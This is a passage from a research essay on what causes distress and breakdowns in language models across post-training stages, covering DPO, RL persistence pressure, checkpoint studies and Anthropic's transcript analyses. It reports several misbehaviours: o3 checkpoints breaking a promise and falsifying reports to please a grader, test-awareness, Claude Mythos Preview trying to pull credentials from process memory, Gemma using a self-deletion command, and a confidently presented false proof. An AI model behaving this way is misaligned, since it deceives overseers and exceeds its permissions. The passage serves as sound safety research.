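| DPO, chosen | Qwen3 32B | 8% |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6% |

The SFT figure explains the rise at SFT well, because the model copied a habit of its teacher. The DPO figures are puzzling because the chosen responses mention tests more often than the rejected ones, yet DPO reduced the behaviour. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that test-awareness fell because even the chosen responses mention tests much less than the SFT examples do. That may be right, but DPO learns from the difference within each pair, so it should be tested in a separate experiment. Similarly, DPO won't necessarily make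 a model more apologetic, even if the chosen responses in a dataset apologise more than the rejected ones.

This check used the 7B model's datasets, but the checkpoints are from the 32B model. Ai2 notes that the 32B SFT data is filtered slightly further, so its percentages may differ a little.

SFT may also have strengthened something already there. Laubrock cites Heidari and colleagues, who found that one model represented whether it was being evaluated even before post-training, and that SFT amplified this representation.

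The trace has two gaps that a breakdown study would share. Ai2 released only one DPO checkpoint, so nobody can tell whether test-awareness fell gradually or all at once during DPO. Ai2 also hasn't released the model's attempts during RLVR, so Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't check what that stage rewarded. The second gap is more serious for studying persistence pressure, because those attempts would show how often the model met a problem it couldn't solve, how long it kept trying and what it wrote as it failed.

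The trace can also be used to estimate roughly how many tasks a breakdown study needs. Bharadwaj and Kirk give an effective sample size of about 200 for each point in their comparison of stages. If a point represents one benchmark, with 100 prompts and eight responses to each, the formula used above for prefills implies a correlation of about 0.43 between responses to the same prompt, far above the 0.1 assumed for Gemma. If breakdowns on the same task are as strongly correlated, a study would need about 185 different failing tasks, with eight runs of each, to equal 370 independent runs per checkpoint.

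Dhoot measured how often the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of OLMo 3 gave a wrong answer planted in a question's metadata. Each checkpoint answered 100 such questions 20 times each. The base model gave the planted answer about one time in ten. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, fell slightly after DPO and was lowest after RLVR. RLVR increased test-awareness but reduced this behaviour, so it doesn't restore every behaviour that DPO suppresses.

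The base model also seemed to hide the planted answer's influence more often than any later checkpoint, though in 85 percent of those cases it had just written a very long response, often repeating the question.

Dhoot's reading of the transcripts is more relevant to breakdowns. After SFT, the model gave in to the planted answer as if tired in about 13 percent of cases. After DPO, open self-doubt disappeared, which is the opposite of what we would expect from apology training. This is weak evidence, because the questions were solvable, the percentages are Claude's estimates, and a tired remark is much milder than a breakdown.

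### Open stages in calm models

Test-awareness was convenient to trace in OLMo 3 because the model shows it often enough to count, but OLMo 3 rarely breaks down. Gemini and Gemma 3 break down far more often, but Google has released no Gemini checkpoints and only the base and instruct models for Gemma 3, so researchers have few checkpoints for studying the models whose breakdowns need explaining.

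When breakdowns are rare, it takes many runs to detect a difference between checkpoints. At the significance level and power used earlier, distinguishing 0.5 percent from 1 percent takes about 4,700 independent runs per checkpoint, compared with 370 to distinguish 2 percent from 6 percent. Comparing mean frustration scores would probably take fewer runs because the scores also reflect mild differences. But a checkpoint that apologises slightly more doesn't necessarily break down more.

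Researchers can still use OLMo to study the related question of what makes a model calm. Its base model readily continued distressed text, but the SFT checkpoint was already calm when Google DeepMind tested it, so SFT may well have made the model calm. Giving the same distressed openings to checkpoints saved during SFT would show whether the model becomes calm in the first few hundred steps or more slowly.

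Apertus is an obvious model to test next. The Gemma study didn't include it, so its checkpoints may break down more often than OLMo's. If a model rarely breaks down, its intermediate checkpoints are also worth testing before ruling it out, because a later training stage may have removed breakdowns that an earlier one caused.

### Retraining a stage

Researchers can sometimes recreate a missing checkpoint. For *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, cbai-eval-awareness reran the first 100 steps of SFT for OLMo 3 32B Think, using the public data in its original order, and saved checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The goal was to trace test-awareness in early SFT. Most of the rise presumably happens there, because test-awareness is already high in Ai2's released SFT checkpoints.

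Researchers can learn more by changing a training stage than by repeating it. To study the effect of apology training, they could rerun Apertus 8B's online DPO twice, once with a judge that ignores apologies and once with the original judge as a control. If breakdowns were less common with the changed judge, the original judge's preference for apologies would be a cause. If neither version broke down, the experiment would show little about models that do.

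The cost of post-training varies a lot. Online DPO for Apertus 8B took less than 12 hours on 24 machines, or fewer than 1,200 GPU-hours if each machine has four GPUs, which many university groups could afford. All of post-training for OLMo 3 32B Think, including repeated runs to choose settings, took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. That comes to roughly $440,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

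Retraining could also help with the problem that OLMo shows too little distress to study. Conmy made a Qwen model express more negative emotion by training it on Gemma 3's answers to OLMo's SFT prompts. A researcher could train OLMo's base model on those answers and then run OLMo's public DPO and RLVR stages, saving checkpoints along the way. This would show whether the later stages amplify or remove an inherited tendency. However, the effect in Conmy's Qwen model was small, so the retrained OLMo might need more of Gemma's answers, or more distressed ones, to break down often enough to study. The experiment also wouldn't reproduce Google's training of Gemma.

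### Access from inside a company

Companies can run these comparisons on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on several training snapshots of each model. Some snapshots had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only", without safeguards or other harmlessness training. Anthropic generally repeated every evaluation on every snapshot.

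These tests were meant to catch dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic gathered the scores of all the snapshots into an internal report, so that a dangerous capability in an earlier snapshot would be noticed even if the final model scored lower. The system card gives results for the final model unless otherwise noted, so readers can't follow a behaviour from one snapshot to the next. The same snapshots could help explain breakdowns. If the helpful-only versions broke down more often than the harmlessness-trained ones on the same failing task, it would probably mean that harmlessness training reduces breakdowns.

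*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several points in one training run of OpenAI's o3. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had access to four checkpoints from the run, which used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to please its grader, the program that scores its work in training.

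A reward-seeking model, which tries to satisfy its grader, behaves the same way as one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the two agree. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. The more the copies' code followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the checkpoint was. With three coding styles and six pairs of authorities, this took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

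The grader's average influence across 14 coding tests grew from early to late checkpoints. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. These conflicts are a useful control because they should also have produced larger differences if later checkpoints had just learned the documents better.

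The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

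The invented documents for the honesty tests describe agents that can't complete a task within the rules and receive a reward either for secretly breaking the rules or for admitting failure. This is close to the situation in which models break down. OpenAI could use the same method to test persistence pressure by giving an impossible task to two copies of each checkpoint, one that believes the grader rewards admitting failure and one that believes it rewards only finishing. If the first copy stopped sooner and stayed calmer, and this difference grew from earlier to later checkpoints, reinforcement learning would have made the model's willingness to stop depend on the reward it expects.

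The o3 results don't cover SFT or preference tuning, and outsiders can't repeat them. OpenAI's models also aren't known for breakdowns. But Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and to a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. In one coding-style test, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. An equivalent study of breakdowns would train an open model on tasks where only finishing earns a reward, then compare it with the original.

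Google has the checkpoints that would help most. Google DeepMind has already run a rejection test on the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash. Running the same test on the production version, with the same prompts and number of turns, would show whether the rest of Gemini's post-training reduces or increases its negative emotion.

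## Preference tuning and learned apology

Apology training begins when raters prefer contrite replies to defensive ones, which teaches the model to apologise when corrected. The apology then stays in the context, and after the next failure the model writes a stronger one.

### Evidence for each step

There is little direct evidence for the first step, that raters prefer contrite responses. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, credit Sharma and colleagues with tracing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to human raters who rewarded agreement. This makes a preference for contrition plausible, but apologising is different from agreeing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to choose between rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot, and they chose explanatory ones most often. The study compared apologies only with each other, so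 it can't show that people prefer an apology to none. It does suggest that raters punish excuses more than excessive apology. Among participants who rejected an explanatory apology, about 12 percent complained of excuses or shifted blame and only 2.5 percent of an overly apologetic or submissive tone.

The second step is better supported. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 32.7 percent of models' replies to a user's challenge contained an explicit apology. The share rose from 22.5 percent after mild challenges to 42.4 percent after strong ones. Most of the apologetic replies (58.7 percent) still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1 percent of replies without an apology. When a model apologises but repeats its claim, the apology is mostly politeness, and the user will probably tell the model again that it is wrong.

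The evidence on the last two steps is mixed. Gemma became much calmer when Soligo and colleagues hid its earlier replies, which supports the idea of a loop through the context. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the rejection test to 20 turns in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. In a further experiment, described in an online post by Shah, the researchers took conversations in which Gemma's frustration score had reached 6, rewrote all of its earlier replies to be calm, and resumed the rejections. The score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns.

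Shah concludes that the model produces the frustration afresh whenever a user keeps rejecting its answers, and that the history does not store it. I think this goes a little too far. The new replies stayed in the context, so they could have started a new loop, and Gemma takes about as long to reach a mean of 5 from a fresh start. It is harder to explain with a loop why the frustration returned faster when the researchers cleaned the history more thoroughly.

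Changing the tone of the rejections also gave results that fit poorly with apology training as an explanation. Insults did not raise Gemma's frustration more than neutral rejections did, and Gemma tended to blame the user instead of itself. If it had learned to apologize when criticized, insults should have made it more contrite. Encouraging rejections ("Great effort!") reduced frustration in the early turns, but the runs that lasted all 20 turns ended with a higher mean frustration score than under neutral rejection.

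### The DPO loss

DPO shows how a rater's preference could become a habit of apologising. Let x be the conversation so far, y₊ the chosen reply and y₋ the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), with r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from the frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The implicit reward r is positive for replies that have become more probable since training began and negative for those that have become less probable, and β sets how strongly a change in probability affects r. The loss falls as the chosen reply's reward increases relative to the rejected reply's.

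Suppose the two replies contain the same correction, but the chosen one opens with "I'm sorry, you're right" and the rejected one goes straight to the correction. If the rest of the text is equally probable after either opening, it cancels, and only the opening matters. Both rewards start at zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose training raises the probability of the apologetic opening from 20 to 40 percent and lowers that of the plain one from 40 to 20 percent. With β = 0.1, the reward difference is

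0.1 × (log 2 − log ½) ≈ 0.14,

and the loss is about 0.63. The model has gone from preferring the plain opening two to one to preferring the apology two to one, yet the push from this pair is still 93 percent as strong as at the start. Other pairs and the limited length of training may stop the shift, but this pair alone would carry it much further.

If both replies in a preference pair apologise, the apology largely cancels out and the model learns little about apologising from the pair. SFT, by contrast, would make every part of the chosen reply more probable, including the apology.

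DPO can only reinforce the kinds of replies that appear among the sampled candidates. Kim and Khalid (2026) found this in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, where they used DPO to train an instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B (which they call the base model) to match a requested emotional tone. When the requested pleasantness changed by one unit, the output's pleasantness changed by only 0.26. Nearly all the sampled candidates were close to neutral, even for extreme requests, so DPO had no extreme replies to reinforce. The figure rose to 0.40 when they requested extreme tones more often in training and sampled a larger, more varied set of candidates.

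Raters probably never rewarded anything like "I am a disgrace", since few candidate responses would have included it, but they could have rewarded ordinary apologies. The despair would then have to come from either escalation within a conversation or pretraining.

### Repairing Gemma with 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues used DPO in the opposite direction, to remove distress from Gemma 3 27B's instruct model. They collected calm replies by adding reassurance to the prompts, such as telling Gemma that finding a solution and proving a puzzle impossible were "both wins". Even with reassurance, 10.5 percent of the replies scored 5 or more, so the researchers kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1. They removed the reassuring text, then paired 280 calm replies with frustrated ones to the same puzzles at the same turn.

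One pass through these pairs (35 updates in batches of eight) cut the share of high-frustration responses from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. The pairs contained only number puzzles from the first three turns of a conversation, but the improvement extended to text questions and eight-turn conversations. Scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

Most of the rejected replies showed only moderate frustration. Two thirds scored 3, and just 33 of the 280 scored 5 or more. So DPO nearly eliminated strong distress by training mostly against its milder forms, which fits the idea that breakdowns start small and build up.

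In the paper's three example pairs, two of the calm, chosen replies still contain apologies, as do two of the rejected ones. One chosen reply, with a frustration score of 0, includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The pairs therefore trained Gemma to produce calm apologies rather than despairing ones, but not necessarily fewer apologies. If apologies inevitably escalated into despair, this training should have worked less well.

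SFT on calm responses failed to reduce Gemma's frustration, and a variant with responses in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher made it slightly worse. Soligo and colleagues suspect that length was part of the problem. On the puzzles with emotional rejections, Gemma's average response grew from 447 words to 836 after SFT and to 1,074 with the teacher variant, but was 433 after DPO. The judge scores only the most negative phrase, so a longer response has more chances to include a very negative one. SFT may also have taught Gemma to write whatever the calm replies contained, including sentences like "I feel terrible".

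DPO made Gemma much less likely to become distressed but did not teach it to recover. In the recovery test described earlier, the repaired model did better than the original instruct model but still continued with high frustration 38 percent of the time, about as often as the base model. This isn't very surprising, since the training pairs contained few extreme replies and no examples of a response calming down halfway.

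### Checks inside the repaired model

A model could learn to hide distress in its output while the internal activity behind it stayed the same. In one of two tests for this, Soligo and colleagues repeated DPO while allowing only some of the model's layers to change. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones are closest to the choice of the next word. Changing only the last 20 layers was not enough, but changing the last 30 worked almost as well as changing all of them. Changing only layers 25 to 30, or only layers 30 to 35, was nearly sufficient, with mean frustration below 1.1 on every test.

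For the second check, the researchers sorted about 1,200 tokens into six basic emotions and measured how strongly each layer's activations pointed towards those tokens, compared with ordinary chat. In 12 highly frustrated conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and about 0.5 in the repaired model, given the same text. In the original model, the rise began before the first emotional word appeared.

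Together, these results make it unlikely that DPO only filtered words just before output. They are weaker evidence about hidden emotions, because the measure tracks how close the network is to producing emotional vocabulary. Training that steers the model away from such words at an earlier layer would lower it too. Soligo and colleagues note that nobody has a ground truth for hidden emotions.

### Removing a behaviour and causing it

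Preference tuning can remove Gemma's breakdowns, but that doesn't mean it caused them. Tuning on 280 comparisons can change the behaviour a lot, and it would probably do so whether Gemma had learned the behaviour from web text, from its teacher model or from a reward.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a 7B OLMo 3 model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. The rate was 12 percent after SFT. DPO on one part of OLMo's preference data raised it to 35 percent, and DPO on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels reversed lowered it to 0.6 percent. The reversed-label result alone would show that DPO can remove this behaviour, but not whether SFT or DPO introduced it.

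A second repair of Gemma, using a different method, supports the same conclusion. Gautam and colleagues used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a distorted prompt as it would to a clean one. The distorted prompts were conversations full of rejections in which Gemma had become frustrated. The target response was either Gemma's own calm answer to the original request without the rejections, or a reply lightly edited for tone. They trained Gemma on 1,868 of these examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions.

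After training, the average frustration score over 20 turns fell by 86 percent. The share of responses scoring 5 or more at turn 20 fell to zero, from 62 percent on one type of task and 89 percent on the other. In some runs, the system prompt offered Gemma a command for deleting itself. Gemma's use of the command fell from 49 percent of runs to 0 on mathematics puzzles, and from 36 percent to 1.6 percent on real user requests.

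This form of consistency training is a kind of SFT, since the model learns to reproduce target responses. So the failure of the earlier SFT repair doesn't show that SFT can't change this behaviour. The two attempts differed in several ways, including the number of examples and the length of the conversations. Conversations in the earlier attempt reached only three turns.

Shah reports that in the control condition, SFT on ordinary instructions alone, with no rejections or calm replies, partly reduced Gemma's frustration, though Gemma still sometimes deleted itself. If almost any further training weakens the behaviour, a fall in the breakdown rate at some stage is poor evidence that the content of that stage caused it. A checkpoint comparison therefore also needs a control with the same amount of training on unrelated text.

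Consistency training has a drawback that the frustration scores don't measure. In Shah's example, the trained Gemma responds to its thirteenth rejection by calmly working through the same puzzle again, as if nobody had objected. That is fine when the answer is right, but a model in a real session needs to notice when it is wrong. The training made Gemma less sycophantic on one test, but on another its rate of biased answers rose by 14.4 percentage points when the prompt contained a misleading argument.

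Gautam and colleagues also tried matching Gemma's internal activations, rather than its output, across the two kinds of prompt. All three versions made distress more common than in the original instruct model, which the paper calls the base model. Evidently, training that targets a model's internals does not necessarily reduce distress more thoroughly than training on its output.

### How related traits change during preference tuning

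None of the available studies measures breakdowns before and after preference tuning, but several trace related traits.

Ariel and Laban studied goal displacement, in which a reply offers warmth in place of help. They wrote 230 requests for advice, some from users in distress and some with a hard constraint that rules out the obvious answer. For example, a frightened, uninsured person with type 1 diabetes needs to know where to get affordable insulin. A rater mentally deletes every comforting sentence and checks whether a useful answer remains. For requests that express distress and ask only for empathy, the scoring is reversed, and unwanted advice counts as the failure. The table gives the failure rates for three checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B:

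| Request | Number | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and a constraint | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Constraint only | 65 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Distress only | 35 | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Neither | 65 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| All | 230 | 35.2% | 24.8% | 9.6% |

SFT and DPO both appear to have helped, but they had separate effects. SFT lowered the total by 10.4 points, about 9 of which came from the 35 requests for empathy. The base model often failed those because it wrote something other than a reply, so most of this improvement is just the model learning to answer. On requests that combined distress with a constraint, the entire drop came during DPO.

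Two judge models scored these responses. Human scores for a sample of 25 responses per checkpoint followed a similar pattern, at 24, 32 and 4 percent, although samples that small have a large margin of error.

Preference tuning made the model less likely to offer emotion in place of substance, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it trained the model to apologise. However, the test has only a limited resemblance to a breakdown, because the user is the one in distress, the model has not failed at anything, and the test ends after a single reply. A model could become better at practical advice and still apologise more each time a user rejects its work.

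Blank and colleagues measured a more closely related behaviour, because it begins with a user rejecting an answer. When DPO used all of OLMo 3's preference data, the rate at which the 7B model abandoned a correct answer rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO, and it stayed about the same after RLVR. But test-awareness fell at OLMo 3's DPO stage, so preference tuning does not change every unwanted trait in the same direction.

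The increase seems to come from the models that wrote the replies. In the part of the data with the largest effect, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen replies and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, and the larger model gives in to disputes 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. The increase did not come from examples of a model giving in. Only 4 percent of the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. Chosen replies were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user.

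Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writer models. Let s₊ be the rate at which the writer of the chosen replies gives in, and s₋ the rate for the writer of the rejected replies. Log(s₊/s₋) explained 76 percent of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. DPO's reward is a log-ratio of probabilities, and when one model writes all the chosen replies and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities. The trained model can therefore learn a difference between the writers that no single pair of replies shows.

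The first step of the chain, in which raters prefer contrite replies, may therefore be unnecessary for training a model to apologise. It would be enough for the writer of the chosen replies to apologise more readily than the writer of the rejected ones, even if raters chose the replies for their accuracy.

The effect depends on how developers build the data. In Tülu 3 8B, another open model with the same three stages, the rate fell slightly during DPO. Its developers had collected replies from a varied pool of models and used a judge to rank them. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with replies from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

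OLMo 3 also shows that giving in to users and breaking down do not always occur together. Preference tuning made the 7B model much more likely to yield to a user, yet the 32B instruct model from the next release was among the calmest in the Gemma study. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size. The yielding test also required answer-only replies, so it could not have recorded an apology.

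Preference data can predict broader changes too. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels ranked the values that OLMo 3 7B expresses in answers to questions on which reasonable people differ. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. To predict the changes during DPO without training a model, they measured how the SFT checkpoint's activations differed between chosen and rejected replies, then compared the difference with a direction for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean an identical order. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work, 1 percent of the data gave similar predictions.

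Most of the change in values simply reflected that DPO made OLMo less likely to refuse requests. This is only loosely connected with breakdowns, because declining a harmful request and recognising an impossible one are quite different skills, though a model trained to refuse less might also be slower to answer "this puzzle has no solution". The method is more relevant than the result, because researchers could use a direction for apology or despair in the same way.

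Some preference data changes a model less. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that widely used preference datasets barely altered the values a model had acquired in SFT, because the chosen and rejected replies expressed similar values. When the researchers artificially widened the gap, preference tuning could override SFT. This is compatible with the OLMo result if OLMo's paired replies differ more than those in most datasets, which is likely because a 32B model wrote one reply and a 0.6B model wrote the other.

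These OLMo checkpoints all follow the same order of training stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) avoids this limitation by comparing five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then reinforcement learning, and SFT then both in either order. A study of apologies could use the same design.

### Counting apologies in a preference dataset

A direct test of apology training would count how often the chosen and rejected replies in a public preference dataset apologise. Dolci, the collection used to train OLMo 3, is the obvious choice. Its instruct version has about 260,000 pairs. Researchers have already searched it for agreement and for compliance with harmful requests, but a published count of apologies is hard to find.

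A count of apologies in the preference data should separate contrition ("I'm sorry, I made a mistake") from the stock apology that opens many refusals ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"). Since DPO made OLMo refuse less, the rejected replies may contain more stock apologies, which could hide a preference for contrition. Pairs in which only one reply apologises matter most. If 3 percent of pairs had an apology only in the chosen reply and 1 percent only in the rejected one, the data would favour apologies by three to one, even though the other 96 percent were neutral.

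Some of the tools exist. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has published a viewer of the differences between chosen and rejected replies in Dolci. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to predict from a preference dataset which behaviours training will strengthen. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of OLMo's increased compliance with harmful requests to individual preference pairs. The method also revealed that training had made OLMo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas, a change nobody would have thought to test for. It could presumably also detect a preference for grovelling replies in the training data.

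The next step is to repeat DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with different versions of the data:

| Preference data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | Shows whether DPO makes apologies more common at all |
| Without pairs in which only one reply apologises | Tests the direct effect of those pairs |
| Without the same number of random pairs | Controls for having less data |
| With the labels swapped on the apology pairs | Tests the direct effect more strongly |
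| New replies from two writers that apologise equally often | Tests whether the habit comes from the writers |

Each resulting model would then attempt the same failing task, once with a user rejecting its answers and once with a program reporting errors. OLMo rarely breaks down, so the researcher would record apologies at every turn as well as the breakdown rate.

The last version is necessary because removing pairs sometimes fails to remove the behaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution*, removing suspect pairs from OLMo 2 7B's preference data and retraining reduced a harmful behaviour by 63 percent, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78 percent. But when Blank and colleagues used the same method to remove up to 60,000 pairs from OLMo 3's data, the model gave in to users as often as before. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar problem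 with SFT. Many behaviours reappeared even when the researchers trained OLMo 3 on only a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. Their best guess is that these behaviours emerge when a model shifts into the role of an assistant, whatever the examples contain. So if a model still apologised after being trained without any apology pairs, preference tuning could still be the cause.

A quicker experiment could test the escalation itself on Gemma 3, which does break down. A researcher could take calm Gemma replies that contain an apology, write a second version of each with only the apology removed, and run DPO with that version as the chosen reply. Soligo and colleagues needed only 280 pairs for their repair, so the experiment would need little data. If breakdowns became much rarer, apologies would be an important part of their cause, although the result wouldn't show at which training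 stage Gemma learned to apologise. If Gemma stopped apologising but still broke down as often, the later steps of the apology-training explanation would be wrong for Gemma, the model that shows the behaviour most clearly.

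## Reinforcement learning and pressure to persist

Learned apology is a less natural explanation when there is nobody to apologize to, as in the compiler case, where the user had walked away. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning creates pressure to persist, because the reward often depends only on whether the model finishes its task.

### A reward that never favours stopping

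Suppose a coding agent has failed several times and can either try again or stop and explain the problem. Finishing the task gives a reward of 1, while failing or stopping gives 0. If the next attempt succeeds with probability p, trying again has an expected reward of p. Trying again is therefore better than stopping whenever p is above zero, even at one in a million, and no worse when the task is impossible.

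A reward for stopping honestly isn't enough to change this. Call that reward r, with a value between 0 and 1. The agent can make one more attempt and, if it fails, still stop and collect r. Its expected reward is then p + (1 − p)r, which is p(1 − r) more than it would get by stopping now. That difference is never negative. Stopping becomes the better choice only if each attempt also has a cost, c, such as a penalty for using more tokens. Another attempt is then worthwhile only when

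p(1 − r) > c.

With c = 0.01 and no reward for stopping, the agent should continue as long as its chance of success per attempt is above 1 percent. With r = 0.5 the threshold is 2 percent, and with r = 0.9 it is 10 percent. At r = 0.9, the agent would therefore abandon a task with a 9 percent chance of success per attempt, even though it would probably finish within ten attempts.

Models learn from whichever runs earn a reward, rather than by making this calculation. Many training methods compare each run with the average of several runs on the same task. Suppose a model makes eight runs on a hard task, gives up early in seven and succeeds in the eighth after 30 attempts. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. Training makes the persistent run more likely because it scores 7/8 above the average, and makes the other seven less likely because they score 1/8 below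 it.

On an impossible task, all eight runs earn 0, so no run differs from the average and the model learns nothing about when to stop. The pressure to persist therefore comes from tasks that are hard but solvable, and the model may carry the habit of persisting over to impossible ones. Dropping problems a model never solves, as Amazon's team mostly did, doesn't remove this pressure.

### From persistence to emotional language

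A correctness check doesn't score tone, so the emotional language must come from somewhere else. Longer runs would give an existing tendency more chances to appear. Even if a breakdown had only a 0.1 percent chance of starting at each attempt, it would occur in 57 percent of runs as long as Claude Mythos Preview's 847 attempts to use a broken tool.

Reinforcement learning could also strengthen emotional language by accident, because it usually raises the probability of everything in a successful run, including text that did nothing to help. Suppose a tenth of runs contain an outburst of frustration, and 30 percent of those succeed because the model keeps going, compared with 20 percent of calm runs. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.21. Runs with outbursts average 0.09 above that and calm runs 0.01 below it, so training makes outbursts more common.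 If runs with outbursts succeeded less often than calm ones, training would make outbursts rarer.

Some rewards also depend directly on tone, because a model does the grading. Anthropic studied this in coding tasks used to train a version of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. On the tasks where the grader was easiest to exploit, the researchers found evidence that awareness of the grader influenced some superficial communication habits. Self-criticism could plausibly have been one of them, but this is unknown.

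A model can also persist to an extreme without showing despair. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Mythos Preview had no credentials for signing a code change and told the user so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. An internal feature associated with persisting after failure was active after each error.

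The researchers also studied destructive or overeager actions in general using emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that track emotion concepts. Anthropic derives these vectors from short stories about characters who feel each emotion. Vectors for positive emotions rose before destructive actions, and strengthening them made those actions more likely. Vectors for negative emotions had the opposite effect. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, strengthening the desperation vector led to more cheating on impossible tests. Persistence doesn't seem to come with one particular emotion, which makes it harder to argue that training for persistence would produce despair by itself.

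### Distress in Anthropic's training transcripts

If reinforcement learning contributes to breakdowns, they might already appear in the runs a model produces during training. Most developers publish little about these runs, but Anthropic has reported on their emotional tone in several system cards.

Anthropic had judge models rate a sample of Claude Mythos Preview's runs from the end of reinforcement learning. The judge models detected negative affect, meaning a negative emotional tone, in 3.6 percent of environments. An environment is a training task with its tools and scoring, and it can produce many runs, so this figure is not the share of runs that turned negative. It is also not a breakdown rate, because most of the negative affect was mild. Strongly negative affect appeared in at most 0.01 percent of cases, in both training and deployment.

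The two main causes were repeated failure, sometimes due to a broken environment, and faulty reasoning. In the second, the model got stuck in a loop and expressed frustration at its lack of progress, particularly when its reasoning was already very long. These loops accounted for most of the strongly negative cases. In a smaller group, nothing had failed and the model was mirroring a distressed user's sadness.

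In one kind of loop, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing, the model writes a different word or number from the one it intended, notices the mistake, and repeats it when trying to correct it, expressing varying levels of anger and distress. It usually recovers, but sometimes it gives up and returns something like an empty list. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 percent of transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in the training of Claude Opus 4.6.

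The researchers averaged activations over 40 examples of thrashing. The vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the model recovered, while those for "safe", "content" and "calm" dropped and stayed low over the same period.

Anthropic first attributed thrashing to training problems with incorrectly labelled answers. That would have made the reward a likely cause, since training on a wrong label rewards the model for an answer that its own reasoning contradicts. But the model also thrashed on things like variable names in code, and Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences can cause it more broadly. Thrashing is therefore poor evidence of pressure to persist. The model keeps trying, but it keeps failing to write the word it intended, and stopping work on the task sooner would not fix that.

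Two longer transcripts are closer to the breakdowns described at the start. In one, Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that can't be proved as stated. It noticed early that the problem was underspecified but attempted a proof anyway. The "desperate" vector rose as the attempts failed, and stayed high while the model wrote that it was giving up and then continued. The vector dropped when the model settled on proving only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked that approach 56 times, then confidently presented an incorrect proof while the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose.

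The other is the run with 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked during roughly the first dozen commands, which returned nothing. The "desperate" vector then rose gradually as the model tried stranger workarounds, such as writing its output into file names or sending it through DNS queries. The "sorry" vector rose only towards the end, as the model redrafted its apology. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown similar patterns.

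In this run the tool gave no response, so the distress developed without anyone telling the model it was wrong. This is unusual in ordinary use. When Anthropic analysed conversations between people and earlier Claude models, 97 percent of those with negative affect involved both a failed task and criticism from the user. Criticism may make distress much more likely, but this run shows that a long series of failures can be enough.

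### Later models and changing measures

Anthropic kept measuring affect in later models, but changed its methods:

| Model | System card | Runs sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
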